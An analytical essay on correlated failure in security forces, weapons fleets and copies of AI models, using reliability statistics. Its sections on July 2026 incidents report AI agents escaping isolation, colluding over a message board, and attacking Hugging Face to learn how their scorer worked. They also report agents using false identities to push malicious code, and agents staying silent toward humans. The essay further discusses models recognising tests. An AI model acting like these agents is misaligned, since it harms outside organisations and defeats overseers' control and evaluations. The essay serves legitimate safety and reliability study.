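A whole group of boats can stop even when nothing is wrong with their programs. In August 2025, an outage of SpaceX's Starlink satellite network left two dozen unmanned Navy boats adrift off California for almost an hour. Marine Link's *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon’s Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, describes the outage as global, while Heise's *US drones dependent on Starlink, Ukraine seeks its own path* says that it affected parts of North America. Either way, all of the boats were in the affected area.

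The Navy used Starlink to connect boats made by both BlackSea and Saronic, so buying from two builders offered no protection against the outage. A second communications link that did not depend on Starlink would have protected the boats. The Pentagon's chief information officer said the department uses multiple systems, but the boats in the test evidently had no adequate substitute.

Sharing a service can also make its failure more likely. In tests in April 2025, Starlink struggled to provide a solid connection because controlling several boats and flying drones at once used so much data. The beta-factor model assumes that the probability of the shared cause is fixed, however many members there are, but in these tests each additional vehicle added to the load that caused the connection problems.

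The owner of a service may also decide to withdraw it. Reuters reported that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, unexpectedly switched off Starlink for Ukrainian troops who were trying to retake territory. Reliability records for the satellites would not have helped Ukraine predict that decision. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a research organisation, told Reuters that Starlink's benefits are worth the risk of an outage.

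### Code, service and use

An analyst can separate these causes by asking which change would have protected a unit.

| Case | Units exposed | Units affected | Share | What would have protected a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | up to 62 Patriot fire units | 1 | at least 0.016 | narrower criteria, or different orders to the crew |
| F-22s, 2007 | 6 to 12 in flight, about 87 in the fleet | 6 | 0.5–1 in flight, 0.07 of the fleet | different code |
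| Drone boats, May 2025 | 30 | more than 12, perhaps all | 0.43–1 | corrected software or settings |
| Drone boats, August 2025 | about 24 | about 24 | about 1 | another communications link |

The table leaves out the F/A-18 because it is unclear how many Patriots were placed close enough together to produce false tracks. It also leaves out the June and July boat accidents because it is unclear how many boats were at risk.

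Mistakes in how a force uses its equipment are the hardest to separate from faults in code. In 1991 a Patriot failed to intercept an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. The software lost precision when the computer ran for a long time without a restart. Ding reports that specialists knew about the error and had written a patch, but gave it low priority because they doubted that crews would run the system that long. Either correcting the code with the patch or changing how crews used the system, by restarting it regularly, would have helped.

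### High dependence and rare failure

A fleet can have a beta factor near 1 and still rarely fail as a whole. Suppose each vehicle fails on one occasion in a million, and 99% of those failures come from a fault in the shared code that stops every vehicle. Then β is 0.99, and the whole fleet fails about once in a million occasions. The three guards at the start had a β of 0.05 but all failed together on 5 occasions in 10,000, about 500 times as often.

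β can also rise because equipment has improved. If the guards' employer removed 90% of the failures peculiar to single guards, each guard would fail on about 14.5 occasions in 10,000 instead of 100. The shared cause would still strike on 5 in 10,000, so β would rise from 0.05 to 0.34 while the guards failed together no more often than before. Software does not wear out like a pump, so a high β for a program may partly reflect how few other failures remain.

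The failure rate also depends on where the units go. Before the repair, an F-22 apparently lost navigation whenever it crossed the date line, and a jet that never left the continental United States would not have had the problem. In the theory of inputs that are hard for every program, the crossing had a difficulty of 1, so its contribution to the failure rate was the proportion of flights that crossed the line.

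The shares in the table can't give that rate because they come from failures that reached the news and leave out fleets that ran shared code for years without trouble.

### Repairing and testing every copy

When a fleet runs the same software, one fault can disable every aircraft, but one patch can also fix them all. Lockheed Martin, which built the F-22, developed a patch within 48 hours, according to Time, and the Air Force then began correcting all of the roughly 87 jets. If each jet had had a different fault, engineers might have had to find each one separately. A commander said the jets in Hawaii would stay there until the Air Force was confident in the navigation system (Cole, 2007, *Software issues force Raptors to turn back*). Ten of them reached Japan the following weekend (Johnson, 2007, *Raptors arrive at Kadena*).

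A bad patch would reach every unit just as easily, so a cautious air force might update a few jets first and leave the others with the known fault for longer. Some fixes take more than a patch. The Defense Science Board said that giving Patriot operators more control would require changes to software, displays and training. Crews also have to learn new habits one by one. The British had to change the IFF installation in their Tornados so that the cockpit warning would work in every kind of failure.

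Testing can also benefit when weapons run the same software. Simulating a date-line crossing on one F-22 could have revealed the fault for the whole fleet, while thousands of flights by all 87 jets inside the United States would not have. Johnson mentions only an earlier deployment to Alaska, which did not require a crossing.

Tests and exercises can reveal a fault that then goes uncorrected. According to the writer Paul Scharre, whom Ding cites, operational tests had shown that Patriots could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody corrected the problem or included it in operators' training. The Defense Science Board said that the encrypted IFF mode had performed poorly in many training exercises, and that the board remained "puzzled" that this had never led to a robust fix.

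Ding blames the way the Pentagon buys software. Under the "waterfall" model, a contractor works from fixed requirements through design to testing, and users give their views when it is too late to change much. He argues for repeated trials with users from the beginning. His main example is the planning software that the US Air Force used in the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, where engineers fixed an overload within 12 hours with users' help. As he acknowledges, this was one mission, and the software did not control weapons.

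The Navy's drone-boat programme is a less favourable example of quick development. A Pentagon spokesperson told Reuters that the tests followed a "competitive and iterative approach", but the boats stalled, collided and capsized a support vessel. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit paused a contract with L3Harris worth nearly $20 million, and the Navy's purchasing office for the boats came under review. However, these failures happened in tests with no reported deaths, whereas Patriot crews and the pilots who flew near them discovered some of that system's faults in a war. The drone-boat companies also began to share safety lessons after the June accident.

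## Copies of one AI model in the incidents of July 2026

The F-22s that crossed the date line in 2007 apparently all failed, but copies of a language model behave less uniformly. A language model picks its words partly at random, and an AI agent (a copy that works through a task by itself with tools such as a command line) builds on what it has already written. Two copies facing the same difficulty can therefore act differently. Describing them requires a failure model in which a shared cause makes some members of a group fail but not others.

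### Shocks that spare some members

In 1977 William Vesely proposed such a model for reactor equipment, the binomial failure rate model. A shock strikes the whole group, and each member then fails with probability p, independently of the rest. In a group of m members, the probability that exactly k fail in a given shock is

P(k fail) = C(m,k) p^k (1−p)^(m−k)

where C(m,k) is the number of ways to choose k members out of m. All of them fail with probability p^m. Corwin Atwood later added a separate term for lethal shocks, in which p is 1. If a non-lethal shock arrives with probability μ on each occasion and a lethal one with probability ω, then, leaving aside failures that merely coincide,

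P(all m fail) = μp^m + ω

Suppose fog covers the gate on 1 night in 100 and makes each guard miss an intruder half the time. Suppose also that a forged order that nobody resists arrives on 1 night in 10,000. Two guards then fail together on 26 nights in 10,000, three on 13.5, and ten on 1.1. The failures of all ten are mostly due to the forged order. Plant analysts use the same model when they assume that a cause that stopped two generators would have stopped a third half the time.

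If members fail only in non-lethal shocks, the pairwise correlation ρ is p(1−μ)/(1−μp), which is close to p when shocks are rare.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit flaws in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone in a sealed environment, and switched off some of the safeguards it uses for customers. Between 8 and 13 July some of the agents escaped their isolation, exchanged messages and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI and Hugging Face both relied on the agents to leave outsiders alone, so in this section an agent fails if it joins the attack.

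Two members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an improvised message board and about 700 of them took part in the attack. That gives a p of 700/1,200, or about 0.58. Fleming's β for the group is zero, because the attack didn't draw in every member.

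The estimate looks precise because there were so many agents. If each had decided independently, the 95% range for p would be 0.56 to 0.61, and a later shock to 1,200 agents would draw in between about 650 and 750 of them 19 times out of 20. That prediction holds only if p is the same in every shock, which a single event can't show.

Two analysts could both start by thinking every value of p between 0 and 1 equally likely, with one assuming that p stays fixed and the other that each shock brings a new p. Both would have given a count of exactly 700 the same probability, 1 in 1,201, so the attack is no evidence for either view. The first now expects 650 to 750 participants next time, while the second expects anything from 30 to 1,170. A single event provides equally little evidence about μ, the frequency of shocks.

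An estimate of p from this event may also be too high, because people tend to investigate shocks in which many members take part. In a group of three with a p of 0.2, about half of all shocks would cause no failures and leave nothing to record. OpenAI describes two related episodes. Before the attack, agents took control of an internal service, and after it, copies of a different model gained access to company systems. An analyst would need to know how many agents were exposed and how many took part in each episode before adding them to the estimate.

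### Agents that joined and agents that did not

Within the July attack, p depended heavily on which agents an analyst counts as exposed:

| Group | Agents | Joined the attack | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launched in the tests | tens of thousands | about 700 | under 0.04 |
| Used the message board | about 1,200 | about 700 | 0.58 |
| On the board for at least four hours before the attack | 533 | over 480 | over 0.90 |
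| Copies of an internal research model that used the board | 1,074 | about 665 | 0.62 |
| Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol that used the board | 122 | about 35 | 0.29 |

With a single p of 0.58, the expected number of participants among the 533 agents in the third row would be 311. The last two rows use Wijk and colleagues' estimate that about 95% of the attackers were copies of the internal model and 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is sold to the public. OpenAI had trained the internal model for persistence, which may explain its higher share, but the two groups may also have had different tasks, starting times or computing limits.

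Most of the 500 agents that stayed out were probably not refusing. No more than about 53 of them can belong to the group of 533, so around 450 came from elsewhere on the board. Some agents had finished before the attack began. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of those still running stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators, and Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process ended them. The agents acting against Hugging Face had also found little of use by then, so agents that arrived later had less reason to join. Counting an agent that had already stopped as one that resisted makes p too low, just as counting single-pump plants would distort an alpha factor.

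Wijk and colleagues document one agent that refused because it judged the activity malicious. Another chose not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. Many agents noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but this seldom changed what they did.

The count is approximate. An AI classifier found the 700 by reading about 1,300 long transcripts, many of them missing some of the agent's activity, so the 500 may include a few agents that joined briefly. The classifier was GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that it misled them. Ghanem and Al-Bander would call the model a component shared by the auditor and the audited.

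### What changes p

Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, yet OpenAI found that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved. Even if all 198 came up, only about 15 of the other 700 could have. Agents allowed more reasoning were also more likely to take part, probably because they had longer to look for ways around a task they could not do.

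The instructions mattered too. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure without permission. In preliminary experiments, this tendency could fall to less than 1% of its former level when the model ran with the instructions and software that customers get. If p fell from 0.58 by the same factor, 1,200 agents would produce about 7 attackers.

The difference is just as large for a small force. If p is 0.9, three copies would all fail in 73% of shocks. If p is 0.58, they would all fail in 20% of shocks, and if p is 0.0058, in about one shock in 5 million. These figures assume that the copies cannot influence each other, but the July agents could. The value of 0.0058 is only an illustration, because OpenAI has published a ratio, and it comes from experiments on infrastructure in general.

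A buyer of software-directed guards should therefore distrust any single value of p for a model. The same program can have a p near 0 in routine work and near 1 when its task is impossible, and impossible tasks are likely to be more common in an emergency.

### A shared cause and the messages between agents

The binomial model assumes that members respond independently to a shock. OpenAI attributed the incidents to impossible tasks, persistence and messages from other agents. The first two are shared causes, but messages can spread behavior from one agent to another, which violates the model's assumption. One agent gave both kinds of reason for carrying on: "task impossible, peers doing it".

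Copies sometimes arrived at the same idea without contact. The agent that set up the main message board did not know that others had started a different one about five hours earlier. Two agents also devised private mailboxes on the board several hours apart, and Wijk and colleagues believe that the second did not get the idea from the first. A shared cause would produce parallel inventions like these. In another case the idea propagated, because an agent looked at a mailbox that was seven minutes old and copied its design.

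Part of the shared cause dates from training. OpenAI found that agents in training had, in rare cases, communicated through improvised channels and been rewarded for it, which made every later copy more likely to do the same. OpenAI thinks the habit grew out of teaching models to cooperate through an official tool. Copies could side with each other without anyone planting a loyalty in the model.

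The agents shared a motive that came from a mistake about the test. They had already found a way to produce correct answers without doing the tasks, but they had inferred from the published paper on the test that a scoring program would read the records of their work and reject those answers. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI ran no such check. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. In a sample of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, an AI classifier found this motive in 97. It also found that 25 were acting on another agent's assignment or an agreed division of labour, and that 21 wanted to help their peers. The categories overlap, and the investigators did not check them closely.

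Propagation also mattered, because a motive alone would not have produced 700 attackers. Participation among agents on the board rose from about 20% to over 90% after one agent found a weakness in Hugging Face's systems and others could read about it. Suppose that each of 1,200 agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding such a weakness. There is then a 70% chance that at least one succeeds. If the agents work alone, about one will attack on average, but if they share what they find, hundreds can follow the first.

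Agents also gave each other orders. One coordinator sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. Some agents persuaded others to risk failing their own tasks to benefit the group. But one agent that asked the board for consent to email the owner of a private dataset dropped the plan when another agent objected that this would be social engineering, or manipulating a person to gain access.

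To separate the effect of the shared cause from that of the messages between agents, OpenAI would have to put new copies in the same position with no way to communicate and count how many attacked. It has shut down the internal model and restricted access to it, so that experiment is unlikely soon. The records show that designing agents to be isolated is no evidence that they are independent. OpenAI designed the agents' environments to keep them apart, and a planner who relied on that design would have treated them as 1,200 separate checks.

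### No agent told a human

The July shock was lethal if failure is instead defined as not warning OpenAI's staff. OpenAI might have hoped that at least one agent would warn them, but Wijk and colleagues searched all the transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered telling a human and none that tried. All 1,200 agents therefore failed by this definition, and p was 1.

The agents' few recorded reasons for keeping quiet were that reporting was not their task or that they saw no way to do it. Some reported to the other participants on the message board instead. An obvious reporting channel might have changed the result. A force that relies on copies to inform on each other should test whether any copy does so, because adding copies helps little if they all treat reporting as somebody else's job.

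### The UK institute's 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found similar behaviour later the same month, though its agents were not set up to work together and did not do so in such numbers. AISI's *Incident Report* covers one type of hacking challenge, which AISI ran 122 times with seven models. The agents had internet access, and AISI had switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous hacking. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created false identities to press the maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused.

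If the 19 actions had fallen at random, they would have touched about 18 runs, and hardly ever as few as 10. This is weak evidence about how alike the copies were, because an agent that starts an unsanctioned scheme will usually take several steps to pursue it. Counting each step as a failure has the same fault as counting three pumps that stop together as three observations. The better unit is the run:

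| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 0.21 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 0.03 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 accounted for 43 of the 122 runs (35%) but 9 of the 10 runs with an unsanctioned action. If those 10 had been spread at random over all 122 runs, Mythos 5 would have had 9 or more of them only about once in 3,000 times, so the number of runs per model does not explain the concentration. Still, the other 34 Mythos 5 runs had no unsanctioned action, although the same model was attempting the same type of challenge. If the runs were independent, the 95% range for p would be 0.11 to 0.35.

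The runs were not fully independent, however. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts and material it had left behind. Later agents found and used these. If only three of the nine Mythos 5 runs had gone wrong independently, the concentration in that model would have had at least a 1-in-8 probability of arising by chance.

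AISI attributes most of the behaviour to a single sustained line of activity by one agent. Each of the nine Mythos 5 runs had at least one action, so no run can have had more than 9 of the 19, which is less than half. Either the line of activity continued across runs, or the other runs contributed more than AISI's wording suggests. To estimate p, an analyst would need to know which runs began the behaviour and which picked it up.

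Shared instructions are another possible cause. In a number of runs, AISI had set up the prompt wrongly, which led the agent to conclude that it had to go beyond its intended scope to solve the challenge. The faulty prompt cannot be the whole explanation, because some agents went out of bounds even when they had everything they needed. But if Mythos 5 received it more often than the other models did, the prompt would explain part of the difference between models.

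The two incidents involved models from different companies, and in both an agent looked for others working on the same problem and tried to cooperate with them. Mixing models to avoid shared errors would not necessarily prevent this, because one model can read and act on a message left by another.

AISI is still unsure how far the agents believed they were in a fictional test, and the evidence is mixed. If an agent treated its targets as part of an exercise, its p measures how often it mistakes a real target for a simulated one. Armed copies that make this mistake would be dangerous even if they behaved well towards people they recognised as real.

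## Estimating dependence from few failures or none

Investigators of the attack on Hugging Face could count hundreds of failures, but most security forces have had few or none. A palace guard may serve for decades without a mutiny, and a new fleet of armed drones has no history. A clean record is evidence of reliability, but the strength of that evidence depends on whether the members could have failed separately, which the record cannot show.

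### What a clean record is worth

If each of 300 independent trials fails with probability Q, all of them succeed with probability (1−Q)^300. At Q = 1%, this is 4.9%. An analyst who sees 300 successes can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no more than about 1%, since a higher rate would produce 300 successes less than one time in 20. For any large number of trials with no failures, the 95% upper bound is about 3 divided by the number of trials.

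Suppose the 300 trials are 300 soldiers who all obeyed on one day, and their failures have a pairwise correlation of 0.1. The effective number of trials is 300/(1 + 299 × 0.1), or 9.7, and the bound rises to 1 − 0.05^(1/9.7), or 27%.

This adjustment is only approximate. The effective number describes the variance of an average, while the bound depends on the chance of seeing no failures at all, and different models with the same ρ of 0.1 give very different chances:

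| How the soldiers' failures come to correlate at 0.1 | Highest failure rate that fits a clean day |
|---|---|
| A shared cause makes everyone fail, and other failures are separate (the beta-factor model) | 1.1% |
| The failure rate varies smoothly from day to day (a beta distribution) | 9% |
| Effective number, with no particular model | 27% |
| On one day in ten everyone acts alike, rightly or wrongly, and on other days independently | 50% |

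In the beta-factor model, about nine in ten failures are independent, so some would probably have appeared among 300 soldiers. In the last model, the soldiers all act alike on one day in ten. Even if they fail half the time, they all obey on half of those days, so 5% of days have no failures.

Spreading the trials over more occasions helps much more than adding soldiers. Testing ten soldiers on each of 30 independent occasions also gives 300 trials, but their effective number is 158 and the bound is 1.9%. The bound on the all-fail rate depends only on the number of occasions. If the force never failed as a whole on 30 occasions, that bound is 9.5%.

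The hazard-code test by Tunctürk and colleagues shows how much an estimated failure rate can depend on what counts as one trial. They had 267 usable answers but only nine chemicals, so the effective sample size lay between 9 and 267. When they treated every answer as a separate trial, the estimated failure rate of the best model ranged from 0.05% to 3.6%, depending on the prior. When they treated each chemical as one trial, it ranged from 0.4% to 33.5%.

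### Two shared failures among forty

Suppose a guard has failed 40 times, and 2 of those failures had a cause that made the whole shift fail. The estimate of β is 5%, but the exact 95% binomial interval runs from about 0.6% to 17%. If the guard fails once in 100 nights, the whole shift fails from a shared cause on between 0.6 and 17 nights in 10,000. Narrowing the interval to between 3% and 8% would require about 400 failures, 20 of them shared, which would take the guard 110 years at that rate.

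Pooling all three guards' records as 6 shared failures among 120 counts the same two events three times, so the resulting interval of 1.9% to 10.6% is too narrow. Large data sets also give wide intervals if joint failures are rare. Even Chen's 17 joint failures among 67 models gave an interval whose upper end was 2.7 times its lower end.

Correcting a clean record for dependence requires ρ, and estimating ρ requires joint failures, which a clean record lacks. With no failures, ρ is undefined, because the term Q(1−Q) in its denominator is zero. A few lone failures add little information. Suppose two guards have failed five times between them, never on the same night. Even if 45% of failure events struck both guards, five lone failures in a row would occur about one time in 20. A 45% share corresponds to a ρ of about 0.6. Records with many failures have a different weakness, since colleagues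 may fail alike because of a shared posting or selection, as in the police studies.

### Bounds that need no estimate of dependence

All the members of a group can fail together only on occasions when the most reliable one fails. The all-fail rate therefore lies between zero and the smallest individual failure rate, whatever the dependence. Similar bounds exist for forces that need more than one unit. If each of three units refuses with probability 0.01, the number of failed orders per million is as follows:

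| Units that must obey | If independent | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 1 | 0 | 10,000 |
| 2 of 3 | 298 | 0 | 15,000 |
| 3 of 3 | 29,701 | 10,000 | 30,000 |

If two of the three must obey, the most orders fail when refusals always come in pairs, because the 30,000 refusals then block 15,000 orders. When all three must obey, the highest figure is only three times the lowest, and a government could plan with that range without knowing ρ.

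The lower bound rises above zero when refusals are common. If each of three units would refuse an unlawful order 80% of the time, each would obey it 20% of the time, so at least one would obey at most 60% of the time. All three would therefore refuse between 40% and 80% of the time. A public that relies on refusal gets some protection however the units' decisions are related.

The bounds hold for any kind of dependence, but they are wide. In Chen's mathematics test, the best model's error rate set an upper bound of 16.4% on the all-fail rate, about three times the rate Chen observed. The bounds also depend on each unit's failure rate, which an analyst has to estimate. A government that can't measure dependence can still lower the upper bound by making its most reliable unit more reliable, but not by adding another unit that is no better.

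### Borrowed records and near misses

An analyst with too few joint failures can borrow a prior, as analysts of nuclear plants do. Zhang and colleagues note that new common-cause events are usually so sparse that the choice of prior can strongly influence the result. The priors also rest on little data. The pump prior draws on 47 common-cause events from 1997 to 2015, only nine of them complete, and the curve that adjusts complete failures for group size is based on two data points.

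The prior matters less as evidence accumulates. Zhang and colleagues compared a pump prior with the generic one, whose mean α_2 is almost twice as high. Switching to the pump prior lowered the final estimate by 10% for all motor-driven pumps that failed to start, and by 33% for the smaller set of such pumps in one cooling system.

Data with no shared failures cannot correct a badly chosen prior. The priors for strainers and generators have mean α_2 values of 0.096 and 0.0079, a twelvefold difference. If a police department borrows one of them, gives it the weight of 23 events and adds 20 lone failures of its own, the estimate is 0.051 with the strainer prior and 0.0042 with the generator prior, still twelve times apart. More lone failures would lower both estimates by the same proportion. A figure borrowed from a neighbouring army at least comes from a similar system, but two armies with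 similar drill may differ in pay, politics or recent wars.

Near misses give an analyst more to count. Leaving out partial failures would have removed 38 of the 47 pump events. A guard's employer could also score nights when one of three guards accepted a forged pass and the other two hesitated. If the analyst gives each hesitating guard the 1 in 10 chance of failure used for degraded pumps, twelve such nights add 0.12 to the count of triple failures. If the analyst judges the chance to be 3 in 10, the same nights add 1.08. Tripling the estimated chance raises the count ninefold for a group of three, and by more for larger groups.

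Data on near misses also depend on people reporting them. A guard who almost opened the gate may prefer not to report it, and guards who trust their commander will report more, so a better-run unit can appear less reliable.

### Staged tests and the limits of testing

Inspectors can create the shared cause in a test instead of waiting for it to occur. Suppose an inspector sends a forged order to the whole shift on 20 separate nights, and at least one guard refuses it each time. Then, with 95% confidence, the chance that such an order defeats the whole shift is at most 14%. If real forged orders arrive on 1 night in 1,000, they defeat the shift on at most 1.4 nights in 10,000. Reaching the same bound by observing ordinary nights would take about 59 years without a total failure.

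The 1 in 1,000 figure does not come from the tests, however, and the tests cover only the tricks the inspector thought of. The 20 tests also have to be independent, which is unlikely if the guards talk to each other after the first one.

*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, by Salako and Zhao (2022), models tests that resemble each other with two parameters, the failure rate and the probability λ that a failure is followed by another. A system that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 300 independent tests in a row. That chance rises to 22% if λ is 0.5 and 73% if λ is 0.9. If λ is 1, the system either passes every test or fails every test, so its chance of passing them all is 99% whether there are 300 tests or 300,000, and running more tests adds no confidence.

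Even ideal tests cannot establish very high reliability. Salako and Zhao cite Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant whose assessment set a target of no more than one failure in 10,000 demands for a protection system. Showing this with 99% confidence takes about 46,000 independent tests without a failure. An airliner's critical systems are supposed to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion flying hours. Showing that would take three billion hours without a failure, or 342 years with a thousand copies running at once. Butler and Finelli made this argument in 1993 and also argued against assuming that separate versions fail independently.

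In the same year, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini similarly argued that an observer who knows only that a system has run for some time without failure should give it about an even chance of running as long again. On this reasoning, a guard that has been loyal through ten crises has roughly even odds of staying loyal through the next ten. To say more, the observer needs other evidence, such as knowledge of how the system works.

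### Expert judgement

An analyst without data can ask people who know the force to estimate a conditional probability, such as the chance that a second regiment refuses an order once the first has done so. This works better than asking for the chance that both refuse, because people judge very small probabilities badly. If each regiment refuses one order in 100 and three experts put the conditional probability at 10%, 30% and 60%, both regiments refuse 10, 30 or 60 orders in 10,000. Averaging the estimates hides the experts' disagreement, so the analyst should carry all three through the calculation.

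Experts rarely find out whether they were right, because the events they judge seldom happen. Their views can change quickly, as General Allen's account of the insider attacks in Afghanistan did within three months. A single figure can also stay in use after any reason for it is gone, as Swain and Guttmann's percentages for dependence between operators' errors did. Experts also share training and sources, so their errors have common causes. Ten experts whose errors correlate at 0.3 give about as much information as 2.7 independent ones.

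### Conservative Bayesian inference

Ordinary Bayesian inference requires a full prior, a probability for every possible failure rate, which few experts can honestly supply. In conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, the analyst instead states one or two beliefs that evidence can support, considers every prior consistent with them, and reports the lowest confidence that any of these priors gives.

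Suppose an analyst is 70% confident that a force fails as a whole on no more than 0.1% of occasions, and has no further opinion. The government wants to know whether the rate is below 1%. The worst prior consistent with the analyst's belief puts 70% of the probability at exactly 0.1%, where clean tests are least likely for a good force, and 30% at just over 1%, where they are most likely for an unacceptable one. After n occasions without a total failure, the confidence that the rate is below 1% is

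0.7 × 0.999^n / (0.7 × 0.999^n + 0.3 × 0.99^n)

For n = 300, this gives 97%. The calculation treats the occasions as independent, and Salako and Zhao extend the method to an analyst who doubts that. A simplified version of their argument moves 5 of the 30 percentage points to the possibility that the force is unacceptable and that the tests are all alike, so that it passes all of them or none:

| Occasions without failure | Confidence if the tests are independent | Confidence with a 5% doubt |
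|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 70% |
| 100 | 85% | 82% |
| 400 | 99% | 90% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 84% |
| 3,000 | over 99.9% | 41% |

As tests without a failure accumulate, confidence rises and then falls. A force that fails once in 1,000 occasions should have failed about three times in 3,000, so a perfect record becomes less believable as evidence of that rate and fits better with tests that could not reveal a failure. Salako and Zhao prove that their conservative confidence eventually tends to zero whenever the analyst allows any chance of positively correlated tests. The fall depends partly on the analyst's prior beliefs. Salako and Zhao's preliminary results agree much more closely with the ordinary calculation if the analyst also gives some probability to the system having no faults.

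Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, also consider records that contain failures. In some cases a system that has failed occasionally earns more confidence than one that never has, probably because isolated failures show that the tests can detect them. They also warn that testing is futile for an analyst who starts with too little confidence. This is the method's main weakness for a security force, because a regiment has no design documents or proofs that could justify the initial 70%.

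### Extrapolating from rare behaviour in AI models

A developer can measure how close a language model came to failing on an input even when it did not fail, but nobody can measure this for a soldier. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines an input's elicitation probability as the probability that it produces the unwanted behaviour. The paper extrapolates from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in a test set to the more extreme inputs that a larger deployment will contain.

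The method assumes that the logarithm of the highest elicitation probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of inputs grows tenfold. If the worst input in 100 has a probability of 10^−6 and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 10^−4, the logarithm has gone from −6 to −4, a factor of two-thirds. The forecast logarithm is then −2.67 for the worst input in 10,000, a probability of 0.2%, and −1.78 for the worst in 100,000, a probability of 1.7%.

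Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models from 2024, with requests for dangerous chemical and biological instructions. When they used 900 inputs to forecast for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% were. They also forecast how often a model would choose a power-seeking answer to multiple-choice questions, though its answers may not reflect what it would do in a real task.

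The elicitation probability is the p in the binomial failure rate model, so m copies that receive the same input separately all fail with probability p^m. A tenfold error in p therefore becomes a thousandfold error for three copies. The forecasts also extended at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test set, and they assume that later inputs come from the same source as the test inputs. An emergency unlike any test or an enemy who adapts would violate that assumption.

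Several newer methods estimate rare failures more directly. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) alters a model to make an unsafe version, samples answers from that version, and weights each answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. An answer that the unsafe version gives 100 times as often counts one-hundredth as much. This can measure a probability of about 1 in 10,000 with 500 samples, whereas 500 samples from the original model would contain no failure 95% of the time. Like this method, *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) estimates a probability for one fixed input, but it does so for an AI agent.

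*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of a rare failure from a model's answers alone. The method generates random prompts, keeps those that bring the model closest to the failure, produces variations on them and repeats. The estimate is the product of the shares that pass each stage. If one prompt in ten passes each of two stages and three in ten of the final prompts cause the failure, its probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.3%. The method has used as few as 200 evaluations to measure how often models produce wastefully long answers. But the probabilities apply to artificial prompts, and Eshra and colleagues say they are not estimates of rates in real use.

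*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) changes the model rather than the estimation method. It fine-tunes the model so that a line fitted to its highest risk scores on a small set of tasks forecasts its highest scores on a large set.

Developers can also check their forecasts after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, had new OpenAI models answer the latest message in real conversations with older models, then compared the rate of misbehaviour in these simulations with the rate after release. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five. The worst was 1.7 per 100,000 conversations against an actual 35.2, for a model that used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched. Most of that error seems to have come from differences between the simulation and the live system. Williams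 and colleagues also note that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million; the chance is about 10%.

These methods estimate how often one copy fails. Copies that exchange messages, as the agents did in July 2026, may fail together far more often than p^m implies.

### Why loyalty is harder to test

Unlike a pump, a disloyal guard may recognise a test, and will then pass it and wait. If guards recognise a share r of tests and always behave well in those, the chance of passing any one test is 1 − (1−r)Q, and 300 tests without a failure limit Q to 0.0099/(1−r). This bound is the usual 1% if the guards recognise no tests, 10% if they recognise 90% of them, and 99% if they recognise 99%, in which case the tests give almost no information about Q.

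AI models can recognise most tests. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test. It identified 98.9–100% of the traditional tests and wrongly labelled 5.38% of real conversations as tests. The model can therefore tell the difference when asked, but this doesn't show that it behaves well only when watched. In the tests designed to detect misaligned behaviour, it reasoned unprompted that it was being evaluated in 1.2–26.8% of cases. With 300 tests and no failures, the upper limit on Q would be 1.4% if r were 26.8%, but 90% if r were 98.9%.

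Realistic tests reduce the problem for software. In the replayed conversations, signs that the model suspected a test were either as rare as in real use or at most 2.6 times as common. Williams and colleagues also simulated the tools that AI coding agents use. When the simulator had enough context, a model asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to chance. But nobody can replay an uprising to soldiers. Exercises with blank ammunition and a known end date are easy to recognise, and a commander who tricks troops into thinking an exercise is real may lose the loyalty that the exercise was meant to measure.

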